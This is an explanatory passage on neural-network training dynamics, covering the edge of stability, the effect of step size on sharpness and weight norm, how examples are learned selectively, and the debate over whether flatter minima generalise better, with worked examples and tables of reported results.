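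Their example is a network that computes w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. Suppose that the true rule is x₁ + x₂ and that the only training example has inputs 2 and 1, so the correct answer is 3. Any weights with 2w₁² + w₂² = 3 fit it exactly. The sharpness at such a point is 4·(4w₁² + w₂²). If new inputs are independent with variance 1, the average squared error on them is (w₁² − 1)² + (w₂² − 1)²:

| Solution | w₁², w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Largest stable η | Error on new data |
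|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 24 | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| True rule | 1, 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Flattest | 0, 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.167 | 5 |

Gradient flow from tiny equal weights ends near the lowest-norm solution. The first weight has the larger input, so its logarithm grows twice as fast, and it fits the example before the second weight has grown noticeably. Step sizes below 0.083 give the same result. Above 0.083, this solution is unstable, and gradient descent moves along the line of solutions until the sharpness is low enough. A step size near 0.1 takes it close to the true rule. Larger steps take it past the true rule towards the flattest solution, which is the worst of the three. Matveev and colleagues found that gradient descent diverges for many of these larger steps even though stable solutions still exist, so it never reaches the flattest solution.

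Their experiments with ordinary networks show the same two regimes. The base case was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Every run started from the same small weights and stopped at the same loss. The final sharpness and norm barely changed as the step size η increased to a critical value, about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on its way to that loss. Above this value, the final sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose, sometimes after a brief dip. The pattern held across depths, widths, loss functions and several measures of the norm, and in a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer.

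Test performance was less regular. On MNIST with squared error, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate step size. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The runs with the lowest norm never had the best test performance. Following a rule such as "flatter is better" or "smaller is better" would have led to the wrong step size in at least some of these cases.

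### Some examples gain and others lose

Oscillation at the threshold also changes which training examples the network learns. As full-batch training oscillates, self-stabilisation adds a drift of −(α/β)·∇S to the direction of training, where S is the sharpness, α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise it and β is |∇S|². For a group of examples with average loss ℓₖ, this drift changes the loss at the rate

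−(α/β)·(∇ℓₖ · ∇S)

For the whole training set this is +α²/β, because ∇L · ∇S is −α, so the drift slows the fall in training loss. But the drift lowers the loss of any group whose loss falls as the network becomes flatter.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this by branching a run. They trained a ReLU network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks with squared error and η = 0.01. When sharpness first reached 200, one copy continued unchanged, and the other continued at half the step size, which raised its threshold to 400. They compared the copies at equal training time for four groups of 50 images:

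| Group | How they chose it | Which copy learned it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical images | Close to the average of their class | Half the step size |
| Boundary images | Neighbours evenly mixed between the classes | Half the step size |
| Extreme images | Typical images pushed far away from the other class | Original step size |
| Mislabelled images | Typical images with the wrong label | Original step size |

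Two further experiments support the explanation. When training reached the threshold, the gradient of the extreme images pointed almost exactly along the top eigenvector. Kwag and colleagues then moved each of these images just as far but in a random direction, which removed the alignment and most of the effect. When they trained with cross-entropy, the gradient of the extreme images still aligned with the eigenvector, but the network soon classified these images confidently and their gradients shrank. The mislabelled images then had the advantage because they continued to produce large gradients.

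Staying at the threshold can therefore help or hurt, depending on the data. With cats and dogs instead of cars and trucks, the boundary images were the farthest from their class average and gained the most. In that run, the copy that stayed at the threshold also better resisted small adversarial changes to the boundary images. Making the extreme images extreme enough to dominate the curvature reversed the result. These robustness results are suggestive at most, because they come from a single random seed and the selective effect itself weakened as the number of classes grew. If they hold up, they could explain why studies of flatness reach opposite conclusions on different data.

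### Does a flatter minimum do better on new data?

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and co-authors made the best-known argument that a solution's sharpness can't determine how it does on new data. If you multiply all the weights going into a hidden unit of a ReLU network by 10 and divide all the weights coming out of it by 10, the network gives exactly the same output for every input, but its sharpness can be far higher. Xu and colleagues extended this to a broad class of symmetries, and proved that in each of them the Hessian trace can grow without limit while the loss stays the same.

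Despite this objection, sharpness could still correlate with test performance among the solutions that training reaches, because optimisers don't pick a rescaling at random. The starting weights and the oscillation determine how evenly the weights' scale is divided among the layers. Matveev and colleagues review tests of this correlation, and the results are mixed. Several studies found little correlation, even with sharpness measures that rescaling doesn't affect, and in some cases the sharper solutions did better. In low-rank matrix problems, flat solutions do recover the right answer, but they also lie close to the solutions of lowest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), so the low norm may be the reason they succeed.

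A low sharpness doesn't rule out memorising either. For example, if 10,000 inputs of length 1 point in random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, any two of them are nearly perpendicular. For each input, one can therefore set up a ReLU unit that responds only to that input. If the unit's response is 0.1 and its output weight is 10 or −10, it contributes 1 or −1 to the output. A network of 10,000 such units can fit any assignment of the labels 1 and −1, including random ones. Each example's output depends only on its own unit, and the squared length of its gradient is about 200. Dividing by the number of examples gives a sharpness of about 0.02.

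Full-batch gradient descent could stay at this solution with any step size up to 100, although the network has learned nothing that carries over to new inputs. In 2025, Tongtong Liang and co-authors called the use of such rarely active units with large weights "neural shattering". The problem arises in high dimensions, because on a line a ReLU unit responds to everything on one side of a point, so such units can single out only the two outermost examples. Real pictures are more alike than random directions, and the calculation doesn't show that gradient descent finds such solutions. But Kwag and colleagues saw rarely active units with large weights emerge in a small controlled test, where the units fitted one group of outliers.

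The evidence on the other side comes from experiments on the step size. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, trained small networks with full-batch descent at step sizes from 0.0001 up to the point of divergence. They stopped each run at 99.99% training accuracy. Validation accuracy was flat for all step sizes below the stability limit, rose sharply above it and dropped again shortly before divergence. The useful range covered almost a factor of ten in step size on CIFAR-10 and was narrower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, and on a version with ten fixed variants of each picture, they reached these validation accuracies in per cent:

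| Step size | VGG-19, 50,000 images | VGG-19, 500,000 images | ResNet-20, 500,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.1 | 78.1 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| 1.6 | 72.7 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| 3.2 | 73.6 | 84.1 | 87.3 |

The ResNet gets most of its gain from the first fourfold increase, while the VGG networks keep improving for longer. Wang and Roberts didn't compute the stability limit for these larger runs, so the evidence that the gain starts at the limit comes only from the small runs.

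They also trained at a large step size until the training accuracy reached 60, 70, 80 or 90%, then switched to a small stable one. The longer they used the large steps, the lower the final sharpness and the higher the test accuracy. The lower sharpness is what we would expect from the falling destination sharpness that Kreisler and colleagues described. The higher test accuracy fits the idea that flatter solutions do better, but it doesn't establish it, because changing the step size also changes the norm of the weights and the order in which the network learns its examples.

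Another experiment makes it unlikely that mini-batch noise accounts for the gain. In a common approximation, SGD behaves like a random walk whose strength depends on the step size times the noise variance. Wang and Roberts added mini-batch noise of adjustable size to the full-batch gradient. Under this approximation, a run at η = 0.002 with the usual noise should do as well as a run at η = 0.013 with noise at 39% of its usual size. The run with the larger step did better, and the same held across their whole grid of settings.

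Wang and Roberts propose that the top eigenvectors turn during unstable phases, and that this turning carries the weights towards flatter regions. In the two-weight network, the top eigenvector at a minimum points along (v, u). Its angle from the axis of the smaller weight is about 13 degrees at the minimum that gradient flow would have reached in the first table's run, 18 degrees at the minimum where that run ended, and 45 degrees at the flattest minimum. To connect such rotations to flatter regions in a full network, Wang and Roberts use a random-walk model, in which a measure of higher-order curvature is equally likely to move up or down and takes larger steps when it is high. This assumption makes the typical value drift downward. They support the assumption with measurements but don't derive it from the training equations.

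*Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024), an earlier version of the work, is more cautious about sharpness. It reports that in some cases how far the eigenvectors had turned predicted test performance better than the final sharpness did. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point instead of at the current weights, comes closer to isolating the cause, since it can change sharpness while the step size stays fixed. Matveev and colleagues cite its success as a point in favour of flatness. But its updates also differ from ordinary gradient descent in other ways, so this comparison doesn't vary sharpness alone.
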